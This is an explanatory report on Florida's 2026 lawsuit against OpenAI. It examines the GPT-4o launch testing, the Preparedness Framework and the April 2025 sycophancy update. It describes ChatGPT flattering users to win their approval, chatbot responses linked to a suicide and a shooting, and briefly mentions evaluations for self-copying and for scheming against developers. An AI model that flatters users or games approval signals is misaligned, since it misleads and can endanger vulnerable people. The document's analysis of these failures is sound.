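# Florida's allegation that OpenAI put growth ahead of ChatGPT safety

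## The lawsuit and its central charge

*Attorney General of the State of Florida v. OpenAI Global LLC* is a civil lawsuit over the safety of ChatGPT, the chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI released in late 2022. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, filed it on 1 June 2026 against OpenAI and Sam Altman, its co-founder and chief executive. He accuses them of offering ChatGPT to the public, including children, to win a commercial race, while ignoring warnings that it could harm its users.

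Florida's lawsuit appears to be the first of its kind that a state has brought against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Kentucky had already sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in January 2026, and Utah had sued Snap. Private plaintiffs had also sued OpenAI before Florida did, and NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* put the number of suits over harm from ChatGPT at more than 20.

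### The parties and the court

The case is before the Tenth Judicial Circuit Court in Highlands County. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* (2026) gives its number as 2026-CA-000295, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists it in the court's own format as 26000295GCAXMX. The case later moved to federal court, but a judge sent it back, Mealey's reported on 10 September in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for an order restraining the company until the case is decided, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026).

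Five of the six defendants are parts of OpenAI. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation governs the organisation, and OpenAI Group PBC is the main for-profit company. Below them, OpenAI OpCo runs ChatGPT and its subscriptions, OpenAI Global is OpCo's direct parent, and OpenAI Holdings owns the underlying technology. The sixth is Altman. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production, and it seeks to hold him personally liable.

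Uthmeier's own lawyers are working on the case with Keller Postman, a national firm that represents plaintiffs in mass actions. Keller Postman (2026) says its earlier work for states includes a $1.4 billion settlement for Texas in a biometric-privacy case against Meta.

### The criminal investigation that came first

By June, Uthmeier had been pursuing OpenAI for almost two months. On 9 April 2026 he announced an investigation in a post on X, Fabbro (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. On 21 April his office announced a criminal investigation in a press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. State prosecutors had done an initial review of the chat logs between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, whom they identify as the gunman who killed two people and wounded six at Florida State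 University on 17 April 2025. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible for it as the person who commits it. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said. At a news conference in Tampa that day, he said the investigation would determine whether OpenAI itself bears criminal responsibility (Fortune, 2026).

The subpoenas covered the period from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026. Prosecutors wanted OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten others or themselves, and on cooperation with the police. They also wanted organisation charts, staff lists and the company's public statements about the shooting. The published list does not include safety-test results or launch schedules, so prosecutors in the criminal inquiry were not, at least at first, looking for proof that OpenAI had rushed a product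 out.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity, NPR reported. The company also said it was cooperating. Florida filed the separate civil suit while the criminal investigation was still open.

### What a complaint is, and what Florida claims to know

A complaint opens a lawsuit by setting out the facts the plaintiff believes it can prove, the laws it thinks those facts break, and what it wants from the court. Florida's complaint is 83 pages long, with 309 numbered paragraphs and 128 footnotes. A complaint is not evidence, and no court had tested any of Florida's allegations when the state filed them.

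In paragraph 8 of the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It alleges everything else "upon information and belief", which means it thinks the allegations are true but does not know them first-hand. This wording is routine, and allegations made this way may be sound, but their strength depends on the sources behind them.

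For events inside OpenAI, the complaint relies mostly on press reports and testimony from other court cases. It cites no internal OpenAI document that the state obtained itself. In the paragraphs on Altman's management, 21 of the 32 footnotes cite a single article, a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. The article is a serious source, based on more than a hundred interviews, but citing it 21 times adds no independent confirmation.

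### Ten counts and what the state wants

A count is a separate legal claim, which the plaintiff can win or lose independently of the others. The first four in Florida's suit rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), the state's main consumer-protection law:

1. Unfair practices: offering a dangerous product without adequate testing, warnings or age checks.
2. Unconscionable practices: imposing take-it-or-leave-it terms on users, including children, who had no real chance to understand or bargain over them.
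3. Deceptive practices: telling consumers that ChatGPT is safe, capable and adequately tested.
4. Unfair practices involving children's data: collecting personal information from children under 13 without their parents' consent.
5. Negligence: failing to take proper care in design, testing and warnings.
6. Gross negligence: going ahead in conscious disregard of danger to life and safety.
7. Strict liability for defective design: supplying a product less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.
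8. Strict liability for failure to warn: not telling users about known hazards.
9. Fraudulent misrepresentation: assuring consumers that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers when OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it is not.
10. Public nuisance: harming public health and safety across the state.

Altman faces every count except fraudulent misrepresentation, which Florida brings only against the company. The count on children's data uses the standard in a federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), but Florida says it is not making any federal claim. Instead, the state treats a breach of COPPA as another unfair practice under its own statute.

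The state asks for a jury trial, damages (including punitive damages) and its legal costs. It also wants permanent orders barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting data on children under 13 without notifying parents and getting their verifiable consent. It seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of FDUTPA. Uthmeier told reporters that the defendants could owe "potentially up to billions of dollars", NPR reported. At the maximum rate, one billion dollars would require 100,000 violations, and the complaint doesn't explain how to count them. The state alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13.

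Florida uses the allegation that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety to describe what the defendants knew and why they acted. The allegation supports several of the ten counts but is not a separate count. In the gross negligence count, for example, Florida cites Altman's alleged push to release the model GPT-4o without sufficient safety review. In the deception count, it accuses the company of undermining safety "in the pursuit of profit" while claiming to test properly. The allegation also bears on whether the defendants acted willfully, which affects the penalties.

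### The central charge as a chain of five claims

In its announcement of the suit, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the attorney general's office alleged that the company put speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety and disregarded objections from experts inside and outside the company. The charge consists of five claims: OpenAI knew that ChatGPT was dangerous; people warned it; it chose speed and revenue anyway; it told the public that the product was safe; and people were harmed as a result. The claims depend on one another. If OpenAI rushed a launch but the rush did not contribute to the later injuries, Florida would have evidence about corporate culture but a weak case for damages.

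To argue that OpenAI knew of the risks, Florida relies largely on the defendants' own words. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe input with undesirable content, such as advice on committing crimes. The complaint also cites remarks by Altman about AI ending the world, designing pathogens or hacking computer systems. Those remarks mostly concern hypothetical future systems, so they are much less relevant than the technical report and are poor evidence of what he knew about the risk to a teenager confiding in a chatbot.

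Florida alleges that people inside and outside OpenAI warned the company. The inside warnings include memos to the board by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and an email from Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI more capable than people. Former employees also signed an open letter in June 2024. The outside warnings come from universities and child-safety groups. The studies of children and teenagers cited in the complaint appeared in 2025 and 2026, so they may support a claim that OpenAI kept offering ChatGPT despite warnings, but they cannot show that it ignored those findings when it launched GPT-4o in May 2024.

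The complaint makes two separate accusations that OpenAI put speed and revenue ahead of safety. The first is that it rushed GPT-4o. Altman allegedly moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day, which left one week for safety tests that needed months, and the Superalignment team allegedly received 1–2% of the company's computing power after being promised 20%. The second is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users and flatter them (sycophancy), and to remember details from past conversations, because both kept people talking. The complaint says longer conversations brought in more training data and more paid subscriptions. Its evidence of motive includes the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the rise in the company's value, which the complaint says went from roughly $17 billion to over $850 billion in less than four years.

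**OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT was safe.** The first page of the complaint reproduces a screenshot in which OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind", and the state responds, "Not so." Other exhibits include a LinkedIn post assuring parents that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe by default, and advertisements that show it helping to run a 2,000-acre farm. Florida claims personal knowledge of these public statements. The parties will probably argue over what the statements promised and whether they were false, rather than whether OpenAI made them.

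To show that people were harmed, the state cites individual cases, including the Florida State University shooting and the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. It also cites research on loneliness, dependence and weakened critical thinking. Most of the cases it names happened outside Florida, and several come from other plaintiffs' complaints. To recover damages for Floridians, the state will need to connect its general account of ChatGPT to injuries in Florida.

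Florida makes most of this charge in three consecutive parts of the complaint. In paragraphs 104–125, it argues that OpenAI profits from prolonged and dependent use, and it cites research on cognitive decline. Paragraphs 126–156 cover Altman's career and management, including his dismissal by the board in November 2023 and his return days later. In paragraphs 157–171, which include the account of the GPT-4o launch, Florida alleges that he and the company knew the dangers and ignored them. Earlier parts of the complaint cover the safety marketing (paragraphs 47–58) and most of the deaths and attacks (paragraphs 65–103).

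### The models behind the name ChatGPT

The software that generates ChatGPT's answers has changed many times. Each version is a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text how to continue a passage or conversation. Which model a person used, and when, matters for almost every piece of evidence in the case.

| Release in ChatGPT | Model |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5, the model in the first ChatGPT |
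| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o, which handles text, images and audio |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview, first of the "o-series" models, which reason at length before they answer |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini |
| 14 May 2025 | GPT-4.1 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant |
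| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, the flagship when Florida sued |

GPT-4o is the state's main example of a rushed release, and the complaint alleges that Raine and several others whose cases it describes were using the model. (Law360 mistakenly gives the launch date as February 2024.) OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o under the same name after launch, and its *Model Release Notes* record that on 29 April 2025 it withdrew an update because the answers had become overly agreeable. Any problems with the tests of May 2024 are separate from the problems with that update almost a year later, but the complaint tends to treat them as one.

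OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, three and a half months before Florida sued. The removal makes it harder to argue that the public now needs protection from that model, though it does not cancel a claim for past harm. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, it described the model's safeguards as its strongest to date and said it had gathered feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners beforehand.

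### OpenAI's first response

OpenAI responded by email on the day of the filing. "AI is a new and powerful technology, and we believe minors need significant protection," spokesperson Kayla Wood told NPR. She listed a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors, a tool that estimates users' ages, a rule that puts users of uncertain age into the protective version, and parental controls. She also acknowledged the grief of families who had lost a child. In the version sent to Law360, the spokesperson added that pointing to this work would not bring a child back, "but we're committed to getting this right."

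Bloomberg Law noted that OpenAI had denied wrongdoing in similar earlier lawsuits. The company's first statement on Florida's suit, as NPR and Law360 quoted it, addressed only the protection of minors. It did not mention the testing of GPT-4o, Altman's conduct or the accusation that the company had put the AI race first.

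## The release timeline of GPT-4o in May 2024

Paragraphs 163–166 of the complaint give Florida's account of the GPT-4o launch. Besides the claims about Google and the single week of tests, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time, and that OpenAI planned a party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. Paragraph 169 names five people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect".

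The allegation that OpenAI rushed its tests has fairly good support, because insiders described the rush to two news organisations. The allegation about Altman has very little support. It is also very unclear whether the rushed tests had anything to do with the injuries Florida describes.

### Where the allegations come from

These paragraphs contain few references. Paragraphs 163 and 164, on Google and the one-week evaluation, have no footnotes, and neither does the sentence about Altman in paragraph 165. The footnote for the quotation about the party in paragraph 165 cites *We basically failed at the process*, a short Futurism article of 13 July 2024. The only footnote to paragraph 166 is an unsourced assertion that the rushed review led Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to leave OpenAI.

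Futurism's article summarises a Washington Post investigation and adds no new reporting on the launch. The Post published the investigation on 12 July, according to a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley to OpenAI, and the Sun Journal reprinted it in full. The Post's reporters spoke to three people familiar with the matter and a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, all anonymous, and had a statement from the company.

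Much of Florida's wording matches the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, which Adam Raine's family filed in August 2025, rather than either article. Paragraphs 163–166 of Florida's complaint make the same points as paragraphs 92–95 of the Raine complaint, in the same order and often in the same words. Lawyers commonly reuse material from earlier complaints, and this is not improper. But the Raine lawyers gave no source for several of these statements beyond "according to reports", so Florida's version is no better supported than theirs.

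Florida could have cited better evidence about the launch date than it did. The Fortune article *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), drawing on interviews with current and former employees, reported that OpenAI scheduled its event for 13 May to take attention away from Google, which it knew would present new AI features at its developer conference the next day. Florida goes a little further and alleges that OpenAI "moved up" the launch, and the Raine complaint adds that the company had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year. Neither Fortune nor the Post mentions a later planned date. This difference could matter in court because companies often pick a date to upstage a rival, whereas abandoning a later date that left time for planned tests would suggest that OpenAI knew it needed those tests.

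According to the Post, testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. A source told Kahn and colleagues that the testing took nine days, with teams working more than 20 hours a day. These two accounts are close enough to support each other, although the same people may have spoken to both outlets. Florida's figure of months is harder to trace because neither article mentions it. The Raine complaint describes months of "planned" evaluation, which Florida turned into months of testing "required", a stronger claim for which it cites nothing.

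The allegation that Altman overruled his staff is the most damaging one for him, since Florida wants to hold him personally liable, but it has the weakest sourcing. It appears in paragraph 94 of the Raine complaint without a source. The Post reported only that "OpenAI's leaders" had set the launch date, and Futurism did not mention Altman overruling anyone. A source told Kahn and colleagues that the safety teams pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date could not change.

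In the Fortune article, the release that Altman pushed for and many staff opposed was o1, which came out four months after GPT-4o. The lawyers may have confused the two episodes, or they may have evidence that they have not disclosed. Altman may also have set the date that Murati said she could not move. Internal emails could settle the question, but the published reporting does not. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), dated ten days after Florida's filing, repeats the allegation in almost the same terms.

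Florida accurately quotes a source's complaint that OpenAI "planned the launch after-party" before it knew whether GPT-4o was safe. Florida attributes the remark to an employee, but the Post described the speaker only as one of its three people familiar with the matter. The Post also reported that OpenAI sent out the invitations before testing began, which is worse for the company than what Florida alleges. Still, the party mainly shows that managers expected to launch on time. The preparedness representative said that he and company leaders, including Murati, had agreed in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. Under that plan, OpenAI would have had a launch to celebrate whatever the tests found.

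Florida alleges that the preparedness team "later admitted" that the testing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". One member of the team said both things, but he also said that a week had been enough to complete the tests. Florida leaves this out, although the Futurism article it cites includes it. Florida also quotes the phrases "dismayed" and "vaunted new preparedness protocol" when describing how employees reported feeling, but those are the Post reporters' own words. The same sentence in the Post says that the employees expected the technology to pass the tests, which Florida also omits.

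Paragraph 169 has a proper source, a post in which OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But the post was about the update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, not the model the testers examined in May 2024.

### The dates in order

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's own documents, chiefly the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), its policy for testing models for catastrophic risks before release, and the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), its report on the model's safety tests and known risks. Press reports cover the weeks around the launch.

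| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Altman announces a Preparedness team |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first Preparedness Framework |
| Early March 2024 | Outside testers start work on early versions of GPT-4o |
| April 2024 | Preparedness staff and company leaders agree on the fallback plan |
| Early May 2024 | OpenAI runs the Preparedness tests in seven to nine days |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o, at first with text output only |
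| 14 May 2024 | Google holds its event; OpenAI announces Sutskever's resignation |
| 17 May 2024 | Leike, who has also resigned, criticises OpenAI's priorities on X |
| Late June 2024 | The four phases of outside testing end |
| 12 July 2024 | The Washington Post reports on the rushed tests |
| 8 August 2024 | OpenAI publishes the system card |

Outside testers had been looking for problems in GPT-4o since March, about ten weeks before the launch. The disputed week was for the Preparedness tests, which OpenAI ran itself, and Florida's phrase "a one-week evaluation" fits only those. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had run Preparedness evaluations throughout training, with "a final sweep before model launch". The disputed week may have been that final sweep, but the preparedness representative did not describe it that way to the Post.

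The outside testing supports OpenAI's case less than its length suggests. It continued for about six weeks after the model's launch, and much of it concerned the new voice function, which OpenAI had not yet released. The system card came out 12 weeks after the launch, so the first users had no full account of the tests or the known risks.

### What the Preparedness Framework required

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Framework, according to the Post. The policy concerns catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. In its 2023 form it had four categories:

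- cybersecurity, meaning help with hacking;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- persuasion, meaning the power to change what people believe;
- model autonomy, such as a model's ability to copy itself or acquire resources without human help.

OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each category, and the highest rating became the model's overall rating. OpenAI could release a model only if its overall rating with safeguards in place was medium or below, and had to stop developing the model if that rating was critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and recommended a rating.

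Florida alleges that the Framework called for outside auditors and "post-PhD professionals" to thoroughly evaluate high-risk systems. The Post similarly describes the Framework as calling for such people if the risks are sufficiently high. OpenAI rated GPT-4o as medium risk, so by its own rating this provision may never have applied. Florida has a better argument if that rating was wrong.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's risk rating for GPT-4o was wrong. OpenAI rated the model low in three categories and "borderline medium" for persuasion. A source told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified the tests by the launch, though the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe to release. The source said that a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o might deserve a high rating for persuasion. Under the Framework, a high rating would have barred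 the release until OpenAI had reduced the risk. OpenAI told Fortune that the higher scores came from a flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk. This allegation is more serious than the one about the party, and Florida does not make it in these paragraphs. However, it depends on one anonymous source, and only the test results could show who was right.

OpenAI wrote the Framework and also judged whether it had complied. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, told the Post that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow such policies faithfully. Breaking an internal policy is not in itself illegal, but it could help Florida show that OpenAI's public claims about careful testing were misleading.

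### Would more weeks of testing have helped a distressed teenager?

To connect the rushed launch to the people in paragraph 169, Florida has to show that better testing would have made a difference to them. Better Preparedness tests seem unlikely to have done so, because the ones OpenAI describes in the system card had very little to do with how ChatGPT treats vulnerable users.

In the cybersecurity test, GPT-4o tried 172 tasks from hacking competitions. With ten attempts at each, it solved 19% of the high-school-level tasks and 1% of the professional-level ones. OpenAI also checked whether the model helped experts and novices answer questions about creating a dangerous biological agent. To test autonomy, it checked whether GPT-4o could copy itself and keep running without human help, and the model failed in all 100 trials. Three months of this work would have taught OpenAI more about hacking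 and pathogens, but almost nothing about what the model writes to a 16-year-old who is thinking about suicide.

Persuasion is the nearest of the four. Aleksander Madry, who led the Preparedness team, called it "individualized persuasion" in a statement to the US Senate, which sounds like the danger of a chatbot working on one person over time, but the tests were about politics. Participants read articles by GPT-4o or talked to chatbots about subjects such as abortion, immigration and the minimum wage, and researchers compared the effect on their opinions with that of articles by professional writers. The AI was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it did better in three of 12 comparisons, which put its rating just inside medium. A model could pass a test like this and still encourage a teenager's despair, because the test doesn't measure that.

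Florida would do better to rely on other kinds of testing. According to the Raine complaint, the staff wanted extra time for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Florida dropped the term, but it matters because the outside red teamers' subjects included self-harm and the risk of users treating the model as human. With more time, they might have found relevant problems. But a tester who spends a few hours with a model can easily miss what happens to someone who uses it every day for months.

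The Raine complaint also cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, which the Raine lawyers read as showing that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o with single questions. The model scored 100% on those tests for handling requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when OpenAI tested it in conversations with several exchanges. If that reading is correct, OpenAI needed a different test, because extra weeks of the original one would have kept producing perfect scores.

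That argument has two weaknesses. OpenAI updated GPT-4o many times, so a score published in August 2025 may not apply to the May 2024 model. And the Raine lawyers claim that OpenAI had tested safety "almost entirely" with isolated prompts, but three of the four phases of outside red teaming used longer conversations. Still, red teaming is exploratory, and the system card gives no score for self-harm in long conversations, so the Raine lawyers are probably right that OpenAI had no good measurement of this before the launch.

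They also allege a direct link between the deadline and Raine's death. They say the rush cut short the work on the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, and left it with contradictory instructions. ChatGPT was to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to assume that users meant well and not to ask them to clarify their intent. This would be a much better causal argument than the party or the missing weeks, but the complaint offers no evidence that the deadline caused the contradiction, and OpenAI might have written the same rules with six more months.

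The timing also weakens Florida's case, because Raine began using ChatGPT in September 2024, four months after the launch. Delaying the May release by a few weeks would not have kept GPT-4o away from him, and OpenAI had the whole summer to improve the model before he started. The state may have a stronger case about the company's failure to act on what it learned after the launch than about the launch itself.

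### What the system card disclosed

The system card is useful to both sides. For OpenAI, it documents a large programme of outside testing: more than 100 red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them and came from 29 countries. They worked in four phases:

| Phase | Testers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development, with single questions |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards, with single questions and longer conversations |
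| 3 | 65 | Later versions with better safeguards, in longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Near-final versions, in live voice conversations on an iPhone app |

OpenAI does not date the phases, so it is impossible to tell how much of this work came before 13 May. Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, tested the model only after the text version was public, and neither studied user welfare. METR gave it 77 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and other fields, and Apollo looked for signs that it could scheme against its developers.

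The part on emotional reliance helps Florida more. During early testing, OpenAI saw people writing to the model as though they had formed a bond with it. One wrote, "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases appeared benign but that it needed to study how such effects develop over longer periods. It added that people might need less human contact, which could benefit lonely people but harm healthy relationships. It also warned that a model that remembers details about a user creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence". Florida makes essentially the same complaint about the memory feature.

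Florida could use this passage as evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk before Raine started using ChatGPT. By 8 August 2024, the company had seen signs of attachment during testing and had named dependence as a risk. OpenAI published this statement itself, so the state does not need an anonymous source. OpenAI can answer that it disclosed the risk, but a long technical document is not much of a warning to a teenager or a parent. The passage also discusses dependence only in general and does not show that OpenAI expected the model to discuss methods of suicide.

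Much of the card is about the new voice, which answers in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as a person. OpenAI warned that a human-like voice could make users trust the model more than they should. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unexpectedly imitated the user's own voice, and OpenAI added a filter to stop it. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* noted that the company had put off the voice function until the autumn for more safety tests. This delay counts against the idea that OpenAI ignored every warning, but it is less relevant to Raine, whose conversations, as his family's complaint reproduces them, consist of written messages and photographs.

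### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI has defended the launch since the first reports. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested extensively, both internally and externally, and would allow more time in future. NDTV reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, promised "rigorous safety protocols at every stage" in a letter to US senators.

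The preparedness representative gave the most detailed defence. His team had practised the tests in the weeks before the launch so it could start as soon as the model was ready. It had also booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He did not think his team had skimped on the tests, but he also recalled that its reaction afterwards was "Let's not do it again."

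OpenAI later told Kahn and colleagues that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. The representative's account makes that hard to accept. He said his team had known that time would be tight, and had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. That sounds as if OpenAI fitted its safety process around a launch date. The team may still have finished every test the Framework required, as he said it did.

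### How the testing policy has changed since

OpenAI has since narrowed the Framework, removing persuasion from the main categories. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, has three: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. OpenAI described the revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop testing for persuasion before release, and they quoted a critic who named children among the people whom persuasive AI could endanger. The persuasion tests had been a poor measure of that danger, but no other category came as close to covering it.

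OpenAI's work on harm to vulnerable users came much later and mostly outside the Framework. In December 2025, Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness and wrote that the year had brought "a preview" of how models could affect mental health, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’* (2025). In a 2026 update on this work, OpenAI described new evaluations that simulate long mental-health conversations. In another post, it wrote that it had also changed ChatGPT to detect signs of risk that build up over a conversation. The new evaluations are much closer to what Florida thinks the company should have done before launching GPT-4o. Florida can ask why they took so long, even if OpenAI presents them as progress.

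On 28 May 2026, four days before Florida sued, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks.

That summer OpenAI did slow the release of a model, Astra, because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had rated Astra a critical cybersecurity risk, and the Framework required a pause in development at that level. The two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused AI development over safety concerns, Fortune (2026) reported. By then the company was preparing another version of the Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

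The episode shows that OpenAI will now accept a delay when a model crosses one of its thresholds. It is weaker evidence of how the company would treat a risk like the one in Florida's lawsuit, because neither the 2023 nor the 2025 Framework has a threshold for harm to an individual user's mental health.

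## The 2025 sycophancy update and the pursuit of engagement

Florida also accuses OpenAI of making ChatGPT flattering on purpose, to gain training data and subscriptions. In paragraph 114 of the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office describes the aim as keeping users "hooked into conversations by any means". Paragraphs 106, 107 and 114, which contain much of the argument about motive, have no footnotes.

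Part of this accusation has strong support. OpenAI has admitted that it released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 even though some of its testers had doubts, and later reporting suggests that data on how many users returned to ChatGPT influenced the decision. There is much less evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended to make ChatGPT flatter users, and the complaint fails to distinguish between versions of ChatGPT that differed in important ways.

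### How training on approval can produce flattery

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a pattern in which an AI model single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate its answers instead of giving better answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, posted on 2 May 2025, describes the training that can lead to this.

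OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal shapes the final model.

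A made-up example shows why the weights matter. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer gets 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, and a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, and the model learns to flatter. This can happen without anyone intending it, because people tend to click the thumbs-up button when they read something nice about themselves.

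In paragraph 104, Florida calls sycophancy a "feature" that OpenAI designed to manipulate users, but training on approval can produce it by accident. But the danger was well known by 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that a researcher had identified the risk in 2021 and that Anthropic, a rival company, had a test for it in 2022. A company that gives more weight to approval after such warnings can hardly claim that the result was unforeseeable.

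The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, published in November 2025, about six months before Florida sued. The investigation contains some of the best published evidence on this part of the case, but the complaint does not rely on it.

### What the memory feature adds

ChatGPT's memory feature keeps details from earlier conversations and supplies them to the model along with the user's new message. This can strengthen sycophancy in two ways. Praise becomes more convincing when it refers to the user's own history and hopes. Also, a false idea that the model might have rejected without the memory can carry over from an earlier conversation as an established fact.

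In its May account, OpenAI acknowledged that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse "in some cases", but wrote that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Florida alleges in paragraph 44 that memory drew users "further and further into engagement", but cites only OpenAI's own descriptions of the feature, which do not address that effect.

The complaint is also inconsistent about dates. In paragraph 44, Florida says OpenAI introduced memory "starting in 2024", and in paragraph 104 it says sycophancy "rolled out in 2025". In paragraph 169, however, it treats both as defaults that came with GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Memory is a function of ChatGPT rather than a property of one model, and OpenAI greatly extended it in April 2025, according to Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*. Extra testing before the 2024 launch could not have covered the extended version.

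### The April 2025 update

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the launch. For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Employees called the winning version HH.

HH combined several changes that had individually looked like improvements, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

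Most of the checks before release gave good results, including the automated tests of ability and behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

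OpenAI then gave HH to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions of a product. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI did not mention return visits when it explained the decision, but the employees' account is consistent with the company's statement that its A/B tests measure "usage patterns", among other things.

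The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI wrote that some testers thought the model felt "slightly off" but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. According to three employees, however, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. OpenAI also conceded that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Messages in the channel would show how specific the warnings were and who read them.

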